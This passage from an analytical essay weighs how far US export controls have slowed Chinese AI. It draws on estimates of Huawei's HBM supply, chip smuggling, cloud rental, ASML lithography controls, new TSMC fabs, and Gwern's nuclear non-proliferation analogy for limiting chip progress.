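Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so the controls would take about two years to have their full effect. Only 16% of Huawei's 2026 chips will contain HBM from Chinese factories. The largest group will use slower memory instead of HBM. These chips suit the stage at which a language model processes a prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. AI Frontiers gives a higher estimate for Chinese-made HBM, enough for about 600,000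 H100-class chips in 2026, but calls it highly uncertain.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggled HBM equal to ten times the domestic supply would raise that to only about 11%. The memory constraint may loosen by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. This is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but up to twenty times Huawei's output in 2026.

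*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. A simple check using the paper's figure for total output gives a similar lag. Huawei now produces about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's compute, and an industry growing 2.5-fold a year takes three and a half years to grow 25-fold. Both estimates depend on information that is getting harder to obtain. American Affairs, a US policy journal, notes that Chinese companies' progress in chipmaking has become politically sensitive.

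### How much have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

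The controls only partly explain China's low share. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in a free market, though their lack of chips may also be holding down their revenue. The Chinese government has also delayed some imports.

Smuggling and rental have made up for part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. China reports importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reports exporting only $0.6 billion.

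The smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI described as generally legal before the new rule. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year. If the United States enforces its November rule, losing rented chips could hurt Chinese developers more than any earlier restriction on chip sales.

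Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, says the American lead has grown from between three and six months to about nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a nine-month lead corresponds to only 3.3 times as much compute, less than half the sevenfold difference between the two countries' shares.

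Chinese labs can reduce the gap by using a larger share of their chips for their best models, improving their algorithms, and training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. American AI companies are now trying to block distillation, so the gap may widen further. So far, a large disadvantage in chips seems to have set Chinese developers back by months rather than years.

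### Does denying chips create a rival industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they give China a reason to build its own supply chain. The controls have also removed much of the fear of idle fabs that holds back chipmakers elsewhere, which strengthens the critics' case. If Chinese AI companies can't buy enough Nvidia chips, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT can expand knowing that someone will buy their output.

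Huawei's software could benefit in the same way. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the leading AI companies use them heavily and expose their faults. As the controls push Chinese labs onto Ascend chips, those labs will expose the faults in Huawei's tools. So far the results are modest. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

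China's ambition to build its own chip industry predates the controls. In 2012, a decade before the first of these rules, Gwern described heavy Chinese subsidies for domestic chipmakers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes the analyst Gerard DiPippo's view that Chinese governments will keep supporting high technology even if the economy stays weak. China would therefore probably have built a rival industry without the controls, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer willing customers.

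Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, disputes this. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that export controls should remain because Huawei can't catch up. Epoch AI's production estimates support McGuire on the size of the gap, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling to China.

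The argument about rival industries applies differently to chips and machines. Selling China H200s takes customers from Huawei, but it also immediately gives Chinese labs more compute. The first 250,000 H200s equaled over a quarter of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Selling China lithography machines would help SMIC supply Huawei for many years. A government that mainly fears a rival chip industry should therefore restrict machines most tightly, while one that expects advanced AI within a few years has more reason to restrict chips.

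### Lithography, logic, memory and packaging

China's difficulties differ from one stage of production to the next, as the table shows.

| Stage | Main suppliers at the leading edge | China's position in late 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV | DUV machines only | Its own advanced machines unlikely before the 2030s |
| Logic | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Half the transistor density of Nvidia's newest chips | Density gap stays about twofold until 2030 |
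| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Little HBM, two generations behind | Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM falls from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028 |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Intel as an alternative | Has large packaging firms, but yields on advanced packages are uncertain | Probably the easiest barrier to cross |

Lithography is the hardest stage to replace, but controls on it take effect slowly because machines already in fabs keep working. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) take effect as soon as buyers use up their stocks. But with money and practice, manufacturers can overcome the controls on memory sooner than those on lithography, which is why Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei to shift from HBM supply to weak chips by 2028.

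During a shortage, packaging is a weak point for AI companies everywhere, but it is less useful as a long-term means of control because packaging lines are quicker and cheaper to build than fabs. Huawei plans to get much of its near-term improvement from larger packages, so packaging failures could still delay the company.

The most durable control point is ASML, which is Dutch rather than American. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling or servicing certain machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill covers the more advanced DUV machines, which SMIC depends on, and would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026)). In the short run, the ban on servicing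 would matter most, because it would affect machines that China already has.

The Dutch government objects to the bill. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media article, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". Chinese state media have a reason to emphasise such disputes, but EconoTimes also describes Dutch resistance. ASML's dominance makes control technically easy as long as the United States and the Netherlands agree.

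### New fabs in Arizona and Japan

TSMC's expansion abroad will reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan, but slowly, since its next fabs in Arizona and Japan won't start volume production until 2027 and 2028. *Geopolitics*, an anonymous online guide to the chip industry, projects that Arizona's output will grow 80% in 2026 and that 2 nm production will begin there by 2028. The guide is a weak source, and 80% growth from a small base wouldn't change world supply much anyway.

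If Taiwan's share of advanced wafers fell from 95% to 80%, a six-month halt there would cut the world's output of those wafers for the year by 40% instead of 48%. The benefit of this shift would be smaller still if chips made elsewhere had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A halt would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

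The new fabs do little to weaken control over technology. They belong to TSMC, run processes that TSMC developed in Taiwan and need ASML's machines. Rapidus adds a new owner in Japan, but it also bought its EUV machine from ASML. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. The worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips remains in force, according to Morrison Foerster. A fab in Arizona or Kumamoto therefore moves the chokepoint for restricting China to another place within the same group of allies.

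A worldwide slowdown is harder to impose when fabs are spread across more countries, because each new host government would have to agree to any limit and has jobs and public money to protect. The United States and Japan have both subsidised fabs to get more chips, so the governments best placed to carry out Gwern's proposal are currently working against it.

### Is nuclear non-proliferation a fair comparison?

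Gwern's main precedent is nuclear weapons. Gwern counted only eight nuclear states 67 years after Hiroshima, though many people in the 1940s had expected the weapons to spread to nearly every capable country. Several countries had given up their weapons or programmes. The newer nuclear states had mostly built crude bombs, because advanced designs depend on practical knowledge that is hard to get from documents. Gwern thinks advanced chips should be even easier to control, because a new nuclear state only has to copy an old weapon, while a country that wanted to continue Moore's law alone would have to keep improving on the best technology in the world.

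SMIC's experience supports the point about practical knowledge. But an old bomb and an old chip aren't equally useful to their owners. Huawei's best accelerator does half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's 2022 model, but a developer can still do useful work by connecting thousands of them. Computing power can also cross borders in ways a bomb can't, since companies can rent it over the internet and download models that others have trained.

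The more serious objection is political, because a treaty to slow chip progress would require the leading countries to limit themselves, and any that refused could gain an advantage. In that respect it would resemble an agreement to cut carbon emissions more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and so served the interests of those with the most power to enforce it. Some of their allies also gained protection without having to build their own weapons.

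The comparison therefore fits the controls on China much better than it fits Gwern's proposal. Since 2022, the United States has acted like a nuclear power, keeping the technology while denying it to a rival. That policy has used the concentration Gwern described, but it gives little evidence of whether the same governments would restrain their own companies.

Gwern thought China was especially unlikely to join an agreement, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international rules that others wrote. In 2012, the chief designer of China's Loongson processors expected them to match Intel's in about 20 years. If China starts making its own advanced lithography machines in the 2030s, the allies that now control the supply of chips will need China's consent to limit it.
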